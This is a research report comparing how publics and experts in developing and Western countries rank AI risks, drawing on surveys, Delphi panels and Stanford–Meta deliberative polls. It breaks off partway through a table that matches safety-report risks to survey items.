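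In the survey with the widest reach, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. The Centre concluded that existential threat was not their main worry. As with the public's unprompted answers, researchers who name other worries first may still take the danger seriously, so the finding is compatible with a median estimate of a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction.

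### Expert panels and African consultations since 2025

Structured expert studies can compare many specific risks, but the largest recent one included almost no experts from Africa or Latin America. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Europe and North America supplied 79 percent of the panel, while 17 experts came from Asia, three from Latin America and two from Africa.

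When panel members each chose their top three concerns from 24 risks, 27 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24 percent the centralisation of power, and 22 percent deliberate disinformation. The panel also rated the likely severity of each harm over the next five years. "Dangerous capabilities" tied with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest rating, and experts gave it a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This category covers deception and self-copying by AI systems and deliberate misuse of their abilities, so it is much broader than loss of control.

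The five African and Latin American members could hardly have changed these results. They had even less chance to influence the severity ratings, because experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and some risks had just 34 raters. Experts' rankings, like the public's, also depend on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by African researchers and practitioners, names deepfakes in elections, dependence on foreign companies for data, a shortage of computing power, disruption of work, and environmental harm as risks. Its proposals include an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. A summary of the work in AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) adds cybercrime, surveillance, online gender-based violence, and errors by models trained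 on Western data.

These lists of risks are unranked, so they don't show which risk comes first. They can also give a wrong impression of which risks are prominent. The agenda includes labour disruption among its main risks, but the 67 Africans in the UN poll ranked harm to labour twelfth of 14.

Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports on a discussion in which experts divided Africa's risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, and listed "militarisation, abuse and loss of control" together under malicious use. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same three headings but classifies loss of control as a malfunction. The experts in the African discussion may have been thinking of weapons that fall into the wrong hands, or of governments that abuse AI, rather than of systems that resist correction.

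Policy documents, which specialists often help to write, emphasise similar risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined African national AI frameworks and public statements, and found that the risks they mention are overwhelmingly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and disruption of work. Kenya's strategy adds the power of foreign platforms and control over data. Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. Abungu also argues that countries in the Global South have strong reasons to care about highly capable systems, so African specialists do not all rank the risks the same way.

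The UN poll's regional results give a better idea of expert priorities in Asia and Latin America than the Delphi panel does. But they group India with Japan, and Brazil with the Caribbean, and they predate nearly all the recent growth in AI agents.

### Experts and their publics

No survey here used the same list of AI risks for both experts and the public in a developing country. The closest comparison is on job loss. In the KPMG study, job loss ranked first or tied for first of 13 risks among the public in Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. African experts in the UN poll ranked it near the bottom. The Western group's experts ranked it in the same place, although job loss is among the American public's most common worries.

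The poll's 18-month limit could explain some of this gap. But a gap also appears in the United States when both groups answer the same question. In surveys from 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts. The two groups were much closer on inaccurate information, with 66 percent of adults and 70 percent of experts highly concerned about people getting it from AI.

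Experts may have better information about what AI can do, but they also tend to have safer jobs. A professor in Lagos may have job security closer to that of a professor in London than to that of a typist in Lagos. If so, adding African experts to an international panel would do little to represent African workers' fear of losing their jobs.

Experts and the public seem to differ more over false information in Nigeria than in the West. Nigerians in Google's survey ranked scams, deepfakes and false information sixth of eight concerns, while African experts ranked false information and impersonation fourth of 14, only 0.22 points below first place. The public in the United States, Britain and Germany ranked Google's item second, close to Western experts, who ranked false information first. The comparison is rough because Google's item includes fraud and the African experts came from many countries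 besides Nigeria.

There is not even a rough comparison of this kind for loss of control, because the main public surveys with comparable lists did not include it.

### Who counts as an expert, and who pays

Each survey defines experts differently. The UN poll found them through networks and referrals, while the surveys of AI researchers sampled people who publish in the field. Saeri and colleagues required either at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Under such a rule, a Kenyan lawyer who has spent ten years on digital identity cases might not qualify, and countries with few AI institutes would supply few experts even if their specialists knew a lot about local harms.

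The definition can change the ranking as well as the numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that learning about the subject makes people worry, or that worried people choose to study it. Either way, the mix of specialists in a sample matters. Suppose that in two countries 60 percent of safety researchers and 20 percent of other AI researchers worry about loss of control. If safety researchers make up half of the first country's sample and a tenth of the second's, the results are

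0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 percent.

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the choice of experts.

Expert samples are also self-selected. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through their database and colleagues' referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined by nominating themselves on a public form or through professional networks. The team acknowledges that volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts in general. In a country with few specialists, one active organisation could supply most of the volunteers.

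Funding may also have influenced which risks these sources put first. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study, and Saeri and colleagues state that it reviewed the design but had no influence on the data or their interpretation. Canadian and British public money supports AI4D, the research programme that lists the African agenda among its publications. Researchers who depend on foreign grants may choose topics that donors like, whether bias and inclusion or catastrophic risk. They may also adopt donors' vocabulary. The Research ICT Africa discussion shows how easily this could happen, since it organised a local list under three headings from an international framework.

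Some evidence suggests that the topics are not just a product of grants. African governments name much the same risks in their own documents, though donors may have helped draft some of those too. Several local priorities also do not come from the usual Western lists. For instance, the Global Center on AI Governance asks in its *Submission to the UN call for written input* for a global fund for computing power, with particular attention to fragile states, and for meetings in places that Africans can reach.

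A survey could test whether researchers in developing countries choose which AI risks to work on by their own judgement or by the grants available. It would ask them to rank the risks three times: by how much they work on each, by how much money is available for each, and by how much they would work on each if a funder let them choose. If the first ranking matched the second more closely than the third, the published agendas would be a poor guide to what these experts put first.

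## What explains the differences between countries

Attitudes to AI vary far more within countries than between them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the International Social Survey Programme's digital societies module, which surveyed about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in three attitudes to AI.

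### How large the differences are

The three questions were about how worried people were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many jobs within ten years, how comfortable they would be in a driverless car, and how comfortable they would be having a robot operate on them.

Suppose that 6 percent of the variation in worry lies between countries, and set the total variance at 1. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is then √0.06 = 0.245 between countries and √0.94 = 0.970 within them. Two countries that are one between-country standard deviation apart differ by

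0.245 / 0.970 = 0.25

of the spread among people in the same country. Now pick one person at random from each country. If worry follows a bell curve, the chance that the person from the more worried country is the more worried of the two is

Φ(0.25 / √2) = Φ(0.18) = 57 percent,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. A coin toss would give 50 percent.

In the kind of statistical model that Bautista and colleagues used, a gap of that size would still separate a country where 60 percent of people worry from one where 70 percent do. The extremes are much further apart, with roughly 43 percent of Finns and 82 percent of Filipinos worried about jobs. A randomly chosen Filipino would be more worried than a randomly chosen Finn about three times in four.

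Even a ten-point difference could change a ranking. In the KPMG study, the top seven of 13 risks were within five points of each other, so a country that rated only one of them ten points higher would put that risk first. The 5 to 7 percent figure also describes each attitude separately, so it doesn't show how much the order of worries varies.

Of the 29 countries, only India, the Philippines and South Africa are developing ones. Adding more developing countries might increase the share of variation that lies between countries. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some apparent differences between countries may be changes over time. Careless answers also add to the variation within countries. None of the three questions covers catastrophic risk. Bautista and colleagues suggest that the driverless-car question partly measures willingness to give up control, but a passenger's unease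 is very different from fear of AI that nobody can stop.

### National income and awareness of AI

Pew's 2025 survey allows a simple test of several explanations. The table averages the country figures from Poushter and colleagues, giving each country equal weight.

| Average share of adults (%) | Mainly concerned | Mainly concerned, among those who answered | Heard a lot about AI | Trust their own country to regulate AI |
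|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine developing countries | 32 | 35 | 19 | 56 |
| Japan, South Korea and Israel | 22 | 23 | 37 | 56 |
| Other 13 high-income countries, in Europe and North America plus Australia | 40 | 41 | 42 | 53 |

Income alone explains little, because Japan, South Korea and Israel are rich but less concerned than the developing countries. Part of the remaining gap comes from people who gave no answer. Leaving them out narrows the difference between the first and last rows from 8 points to 5.

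If income explained the differences, it would also have to affect two kinds of job worries in opposite ways. The Pew and Gallup International surveys found that people in poorer countries were less pessimistic about jobs in their country but more worried about their own jobs.

The Pew researcher Moira Fagan suggested in The News International that awareness of AI may explain the link between income and pessimism about jobs. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's output per person and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together.

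Awareness is only weakly related to general concern. Across the same 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who have heard a lot about AI and the share who are mainly concerned is 0.36, and it falls to 0.23 when only people who answered the question on concern are counted. With so few countries, chance can easily produce a correlation below about 0.4. Awareness may explain expectations about jobs better than general concern.

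### Why countries and people can show opposite patterns

A correlation across countries need not hold among the people within them. In South Korea, 39 percent of adults who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. The comparison between South Korea and Japan runs the other way. More adults in Japan had heard a lot about AI, 53 percent against 21 percent in South Korea, but fewer were mainly excited, 16 percent against 22 percent.

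Both patterns can exist because a national average also reflects conditions that people in a country share, such as their labour market and their politics. The South Korean figures imply that about 14 percent of those who had heard nothing were mainly excited. If South Koreans had heard as much about AI as the Japanese, and people at each level of awareness kept their present views, the share mainly excited would be

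0.53 × 39 + 0.36 × 19 + 0.11 × 14 = 29 percent.

More awareness would therefore have made South Koreans more excited about AI than they are, and even less like the Japanese. This calculation assumes that newly informed people would think like people who are already well informed. They might not, since some people follow AI news because they already liked the technology.

### Personal use of AI

Gallup's survey also gives reason to doubt that personal use explains the differences between countries. Gault reports that heavier users of AI generally trust it more and feel more positive about it. Yet Gallup also describes high worry in wealthy countries with many daily users, which it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

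Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that frequent use, greater trust and lower worry are strongly related, but that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Surveying each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

How much people use AI in rich and poor countries is uncertain. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. By the first quarter of 2026, the figures were 27.5 percent in developed countries and 15.4 percent in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymous usage data, adjusted for differences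 in devices, internet access and population. KPMG's online samples instead showed more use in emerging economies, because they left out people who are offline.

In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, people in developing countries are mostly less worried about AI than people in developed countries, even though they use it less, according to Microsoft's figures. If using AI reassures people, something else must outweigh the effect of low use.

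Changes over time don't clearly show that using AI reassures people either. Google reports that chatbot use in the United States rose from 29 to 40 percent in a year, but only 33 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned. In Mexico, AI use rose by 23 points, and Google describes enthusiasm there as sustained rather than rising. Late adopters may be less keen on AI than early users, which would hide any reassuring effect of use on individuals.

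### Age, education and type of work

Developing countries mostly have younger populations, and young people are often more enthusiastic about AI. The Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* reports 2025 Ipsos data showing that people in countries with a median age under 35 were notably more excited about AI, including 80 percent of people in Indonesia, 75 percent in Malaysia and 67 percent in India. People in some Asian countries with older populations were also more excited than their age would suggest.

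Age structure can account for only a small part of the differences in concern. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 percent of Americans aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, as were 47 percent of those under 35. If 20 of every 100 American adults were under 35 instead of over 50, the national figure would fall by

0.20 × (54 − 47) = 1.4 points.

The gap between the United States and India was 31 points. Even with Greece's 41-point age gap, the largest in the survey, the same change would lower concern by only about 8 points. The age effect can also change over time, since the Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that concern among young Americans has continued to climb.

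Differences in education do not explain why people in developing countries are less concerned about AI than people in Western ones. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned, so lower levels of schooling should make developing countries more concerned.

Pew's two education groups are also not equivalent across countries. Someone who finished upper secondary school but went no further counts as more educated in Kenya and less educated in Canada. Pew's results still show how views differ by education within each country.

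The kinds of work people do may explain why countries differ in their worry about job loss. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's survey, people in advanced economies were the most pessimistic and were acutely worried about white-collar and entry-level jobs. Chatbots can do many office tasks, and rich countries have more office workers. The Philippines, with its call centres, also fits this explanation.

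But roughly 43 percent of people in Finland worried about jobs, compared with roughly 68 percent in the United States, although both countries have large office workforces. Unemployment benefits or trade unions might explain that difference better than the work people do. A proper test would compare clerks with farm workers and drivers within Finland, the United States and the Philippines, but no published cross-national results make that comparison.

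### Trust in government

Trust in government is a more consistent explanation than awareness or use, because higher trust goes with lower concern both across countries and among individuals. Across Pew's 25 countries, concern was lower where more people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with a correlation of −0.51. In 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more trusting than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was largest in Greece, where 51 percent of those mainly excited trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16 percent of those mainly concerned.

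Greece and India contribute much of the correlation. Greeks had the least trust of any public, at 22 percent, and Indians the most, at 89 percent. Without the two countries, the correlation weakens to about −0.35, which could be due to chance.

People with low trust in their government may fear AI because they expect the government to handle it badly. Alternatively, people who like AI may trust regulators because they expect little to go wrong. Supporters of governing parties were also more trusting in most countries, so the answers partly reflect opinions of whoever is in power.

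Average trust in one's own country to regulate AI is nearly the same in developing and Western countries, at 56 and 53 percent, so it cannot explain why developing countries as a group are less concerned. Trust is more useful for explaining differences within each group. Only 36 percent of Brazilians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 89 percent of Indians, and Brazilians were far more concerned. Germans and Greeks differed in the same way.

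### Media coverage and a general tendency to worry

News coverage could affect both how much people worry and which risk they think of first. Someone who reads mainly about layoffs will probably rank job loss higher than someone who reads mainly about deepfakes. None of the large surveys recorded what AI news each respondent had seen, so they cannot test this. Comparing the number of articles in each country would not be enough, because the people who worry may not have read them.

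Research on misinformation suggests that worry about a risk can depend on more than the danger itself. Knuutila, Neudert and Howard (2022), in *Who is afraid of fake news?*, analysed answers from 154,195 people in 142 countries. Among regular internet users, 74.2 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean worried about misinformation, compared with 31.2 percent in South Asia. These differences were unrelated to how common misinformation was.

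Pew found a similar contrast over AI, with Brazilians, Argentines and Mexicans more concerned than Indians. Knuutila and colleagues published their results before ChatGPT existed, so part of the difference over AI may come from an older, more general wariness. Diego-Rosell similarly suggested that stress in Egypt and the Palestinian territories could affect feelings about AI.

A general tendency to worry could explain large gaps in overall concern without changing the order in which people rank AI risks.

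### Culture

Writers often turn to culture when income and age don't explain the differences between countries. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* attributes Japan's positive view of AI to the everyday presence of robots there and an emphasis on harmony. Bautista and colleagues did find that Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. But respondents in the Philippines, also in Asia, were the most concerned on all three questions. South Koreans, yet, are also among the publics most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs. "Asian culture" is therefore too broad to explain these results, and even people who share a national culture can view some uses of AI more favorably than others.

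A better test measures people's values instead of inferring them from nationality. *Conditional Values* grouped respondents in 24 national samples by their values and social position. The grouping excluded their attitudes to AI and any details that served as proxies for their country. The study also built models using data from all but one country, then tested how well they predicted views in the remaining one.

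Some characteristics predicted favourable views of AI in many countries, while others mattered only in certain places. Different combinations of belief in progress, resources, institutions, authority and openness could lead to similarly favourable views, so low concern in India and in South Korea may have different causes. However, the study examined how favourably people view AI, not which risks they put first.

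### Academic comparisons of richer and poorer regions

*Risk Perceptions of Misinformation Exposure Across Platforms Issues Modalities and Countries*, published in The International Journal of Press/Politics, is about misinformation rather than AI. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes it in the entry *studies on risk perceptions across the Global North and South* as a comparison of how people in the two regions see the risks of AI.

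That study has original data from 3,718 people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the United States, Spain and the Netherlands. News users in all seven countries thought much of the information around them was false, and they generally suspected political advertising more than scientific evidence. Its "South" is four Latin American countries, including high-income Chile, so it cannot show how Africans or Asians rank misinformation, let alone AI risks.

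*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* has no original survey data. It reviews English-language articles and policy documents published from 2018 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT's release. The nine non-Western countries it selected do not include India, Nigeria or Indonesia. The review contrasts Western concern about privacy with African concern about dependence on foreign technology, but it lists job displacement as a worry in both regions. These themes come from the writing of scholars and officials, and the public may rank them differently.

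The wider literature has a similar imbalance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. The United States featured in 28.3 percent of them and India in 5.6 percent, while only 10.4 percent compared several countries. Many of the studies treat trust in institutions as important, which fits Pew's results. But studies from a few rich countries cannot show that trust has the same effect in Nigeria or Indonesia.

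| Work | Evidence | Places | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bautista and colleagues | Survey data | 29, three of them developing | Jobs, driverless cars, robotic surgery |
| *Conditional Values* | Survey data | 24 | Favourable views of AI |
| *Risk Perceptions of Misinformation Exposure* | Original survey data | Seven, three of them developing | Misinformation, not AI |
| *Cultural and Regional Influences* | Literature review | Nine non-Western countries and the West | Concerns about AI in published work |
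| Biały and colleagues | Literature review | Mostly Western countries | Public attitudes to AI |

Biały and colleagues also found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies. Researchers therefore have some data to explain why countries differ in general concern about AI or in worry about jobs, but almost none to explain why they differ in how much they worry about losing control of AI.

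## How views change after information and discussion

Surveys mostly record people's first answers, whereas people who join a public consultation usually read about the subject, hear arguments against their own view and have time to change their mind. This difference matters most where people start out knowing little about AI, as many do in Kenya. If a weekend of discussion would change their views, a poll is a poor guide to what they would ask for in a consultation.

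A deliberative poll measures how views change by surveying a representative group before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI with Meta, which builds its own AI models.

### How a deliberative poll works

The lab's first forum on generative AI took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe each stage. In Brazil it went as follows:

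1. *Recruitment.* Ideally, organisers draw people at random from the whole population. Stanford instead used the polling firm YouGov, which interviewed 4,003 members of an online panel that people join by choice.
2. *First survey.* Respondents rated proposals about chatbots from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). They also said whether they would join a weekend of online discussion, and 1,533 were interested.
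3. *Two groups.* The organisers invited 1,061 of the interested people and kept the other 472 as a control group, which answered the surveys but received no information and held no discussions.
4. *Briefing.* Participants received written and video material with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked it.
5. *Small groups.* People talked by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted those who stayed quiet and stepped in if anyone was rude.
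6. *Experts.* Each group agreed on questions, which experts with competing views answered in a session for everyone.
7. *Second survey.* Afterwards, 336 participants and 362 members of the control group answered the questions again.

To estimate the effect of the event, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Brazilian participants' average support fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose by about 0.09. The estimated effect is therefore

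−1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15 points,

the largest for any proposal in Brazil.

The subtraction removes the effect of news that reached both groups, but it doesn't correct for who chose to attend. Only 32 percent of the invited Brazilians took part, compared with 77 percent of the control group, who just had to fill in a second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend taking part may also be more willing to change their minds.

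Most opinions moved little. Of 36 proposals, the estimated effect was statistically significant for 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two in each country. Samples of this size can miss small changes, but for most of these proposals, people's answers before the information and discussion were a fair guide to their answers afterward.

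### More positive views in every country

In October 2024 the lab and Meta held a second forum on generative AI, in four developing countries (India, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey) and Saudi Arabia. Nearly 900 people took part and another 1,033 formed the control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The participants discussed 19 proposals about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

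The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has since compiled several forums' results on one question. The figures are the percentage of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, a measure that combines everyday life, work and personal life.

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
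| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 |

Participants became more positive everywhere, though hardly at all in South Africa. Countries did not generally move closer together. In 2023 the gap between Brazil and the average of the three Western countries narrowed only from 20 points to 18, and in 2024 the gap between Nigeria and South Africa grew from 14.5 points to 24.9. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that, after discussion, 82.8 percent of Nigerians but only 58.1 percent of South Africans wanted agents to remember their past behaviour by default.

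Discussion may not have caused all of the increase, because many participants also tried AI for the first time between the two surveys. In Brazil, the share who had used a chatbot rose from 62.0 to 74.3 percent. If a third of these new users had come to see AI as positive, they would account for the country's whole 4.1-point rise. This explanation is less convincing in Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that use there rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent. More than four in five new users would therefore have had to change their minds to produce Turkey's 11.8-point rise.

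Americans' views also changed less over a weekend of discussion than they did between 2023 and 2025. In 2025, 47.2 percent were positive about AI after the discussion, compared with 49.8 percent of a different group in 2023 before any discussion.

### Beliefs about harms in Brazil and the West

The 2023 forum also asked participants whether they agreed with five statements about particular harms or problems that chatbots cause. These answers are more relevant to how people rank risks. The Western figures are simple averages for Germany, Spain and the United States.

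| Percentage who agreed that chatbots | Brazil, before → after | Western average, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread questions or give wrong answers | 52.0 → 50.3 | 70.8 → 73.3 | 18.8 → 23.0 |
| Raise privacy and security concerns | 63.9 → 65.8 | 65.3 → 71.7 | 1.4 → 5.9 |
| Will cost students their critical thinking | 59.9 → 52.8 | 64.3 → 62.0 | 4.4 → 9.2 |
| Replicate biases in their data | 47.7 → 50.6 | 55.4 → 64.3 | 7.7 → 13.7 |
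| Increase the spread of fake news | 40.8 → 32.4 | 50.4 → 50.4 | 9.6 → 18.0 |

Brazilians started out agreeing less than the Western participants with all five statements, and every gap grew. This is weak evidence that views moved apart. The same 336 Brazilians answered all five questions, so a general rise in their enthusiasm could have widened several gaps at once. Chang and colleagues do not mark Brazil's fall on fake news as statistically significant, and their comparison with the control group covers the proposals, not these statements.

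The order of the statements changed much less than the gaps did. Fake news stayed last in both Brazil and the Western average. Wrong answers stayed first in the Western average, and privacy stayed first in Brazil. Bias moved up one place in each, though in Brazil it ended only 0.3 points ahead of wrong answers. These rankings reflect agreement that a problem exists, which is not the same as worry about it.

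Chang and colleagues write that participants also highlighted job displacement, privacy violations and misinformation. The questionnaire had statements on privacy and fake news but none on job loss, so participants seem to have raised that risk themselves. The paper gives no breakdown by country, so the concern about jobs could have come mainly from Americans or mainly from Brazilians.

### AI that acts on its own

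The published results from these forums don't show whether worry about loss of control rose or fell. The closest evidence is about how much independence people would give an AI product.

Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that support for letting agents act autonomously fell after discussion when the proposal did not guarantee transparency. The largest rise in approval, 17.9 percent, was for letting users choose what an agent remembers and update those settings. Nigerians were keener on autonomy, with 92 percent agreeing that agents that complete tasks on their own would save time, although we can infer little about their fears from that answer.

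Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 forum of 503 people from India and the United States. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. They became more open to risky uses with safeguards such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. They wanted a working veto over an assistant, but this doesn't show whether they also feared systems that could override a veto. A sponsor developing assistants has less reason to ask about that.

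In the American results from another forum that month, opposition to AI glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent. Support fell by only 2.2 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 9.4, so about half of the net rise in opposition could have come from people who previously had no view. Among those with a view, opposition still rose from 63 to 76 percent. Discussion could change the overall figures more in countries where many more people start without an opinion, even if few people reverse their views.

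### Global Dialogues and citizens' assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, reaches many more countries. Its Global Dialogues recruit about 1,000 people per round through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and use a discussion platform called Remesh. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes Remesh sessions, in which participants write short answers to a question, then vote on other people's answers or choose between two of them. A session usually has about ten such questions and lasts between 15 minutes and an hour.

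Nobody can vote on a thousand answers, so Remesh estimates the missing votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 percent for these estimates. That may be accurate enough for popular opinions but not for rare ones. If only 20 percent of people agreed with a statement about uncontrollable AI, a program that predicted that everyone would disagree would be right 80 percent of the time but would show no support for the statement. The multiple-choice questions in Global Dialogues don't have this problem.

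In the 2025 rounds, 55 percent of people expected AI to make good jobs less available and 28 percent expected the opposite, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Far more, 87.4 percent, feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, which other surveys leave out of their main lists of risks. The questions were separate, so the figures don't show which worry people would put first.

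The ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in public decisions. Of these, 70.6 percent thought AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than people, and 65.8 percent thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, yet 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. These answers concern the gradual handover of decisions to AI rather than loss of control in the strict sense.

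The Project has called its participants a "representative sample of the globe". Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested seven rounds, and Hadfield himself is at the Project. Their index is

1 − ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p is a group's share of the sample, q is its share of the world's population, and Σ adds up the differences over all groups. A perfect match scores 1. The samples averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, where even an ideal sample of 1,000 would reach just 0.79. Even a perfect score would not show how well the sample represents people who are offline. And 1,103 people in 69 countries is an average of 16 per country, far too few to compare Kenya with Canada.

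The published findings also give only one answer per question and include no survey from before the exchange of views, so they show what people think while reading one another's statements but not whether reading them changed their views.

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group meets over several days and writes recommendations. This would give people more room to raise their own concerns than a questionnaire about someone else's proposals. No assembly on AI held in a developing country since 2025 appears to have published a ranking of risks or a comparison of participants' views before and after the assembly.

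### Sponsors, dropout and the organisers' replies

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users, and the topics suited a company that designs chatbots. The 2024 proposals covered topics such as memory, personalisation and emotional cues. Stanford's list of subjects does not include job loss, fraud or loss of control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these regions broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". Participants favoured personalisation with safeguards, but nobody asked them whether it mattered more than stopping scams.

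Meta ran the November 2025 forum on agents with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The organisers point out that academics and non-profit groups vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. Two of the academics' institutions are in India. One of the non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project, also designed a round of Global Dialogues in partnership with the forum, as its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains. Vetting can make the arguments on each proposal fairer, but the vetters can add a missing risk to the agenda only if the sponsors agree.

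Chang and colleagues argue that their results apply to each country's general population, because they weighted the samples and because participants and controls held similar views at the start. But the control group also came from YouGov's panel and had also volunteered for a weekend on AI, so its resemblance to the participants doesn't show that either group resembled other Brazilians. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, 62 percent of the Brazilian participants had already used a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project is more cautious about its ninth round, which it describes as a structured dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll. It reports that 67 percent of participants were under 35.

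Language narrowed the samples further. The 2024 discussions were in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which left out Nigerians who speak only Hausa and South Africans who speak only Zulu. Many people also dropped out. In India, 1,068 people answered the first survey, 570 were in the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after the discussions.

Stanford hopes that informed opinion can give companies "durable steers", but its 2023 and 2024 forums surveyed people only twice. A third survey six months later would show whether Nigerians were still 11 points more positive after returning to their usual sources of news.

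Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta have responded to some criticism. According to the lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta will publish more about how it uses the results, and the lab will hold calls with past participants to explain what followed. Meta is also supporting independent researchers who will analyse the data. *Rebuilding Trust?*, by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, examines whether taking part in the 2023 forum changed people's trust in the company that sponsored it.

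## Whether broader participation would change governance priorities

The effect of broader participation on governance priorities depends partly on how much each country's answers count when they are combined into one ranking. Someone would have to decide this even if perfect surveys existed for every country. The effect also depends on whether the risks people worry about are on the negotiators' list.

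### A procedure for testing the claim

The test has five steps:

1. List the risks that current governance documents treat as most important.
2. Match each risk to a survey question.
3. Give each country, or group of countries, a weight.
4. Combine the answers and put the risks in order.
5. Change the weights and note where the order changes.

Bengio and colleagues list eight risks in the latest *International AI Safety Report* but don't rank them, so the list shows which risks specialists selected, but not which they would deal with first. The table puts each risk beside the closest item in the KPMG or Google survey.

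| Risk in the safety report | Closest survey item | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Scams, deepfakes and false information (Google) | Good, but the item merges three worries |
| Influence and manipulation | Misinformation or disinformation (KPMG) | Fair |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking or malware (KPMG) | Mixes stolen passwords with attacks on power grids |
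| Biological and chemical risks | None | – |
| Reliability | Inaccurate outcomes; system failure (KPMG) | Good |
| Loss of control | None | – |
| Labour market impacts | Job loss (both surveys) | Good |
| Risks to human autonomy | Loss of skills and dependency (KPMG) | Partial |

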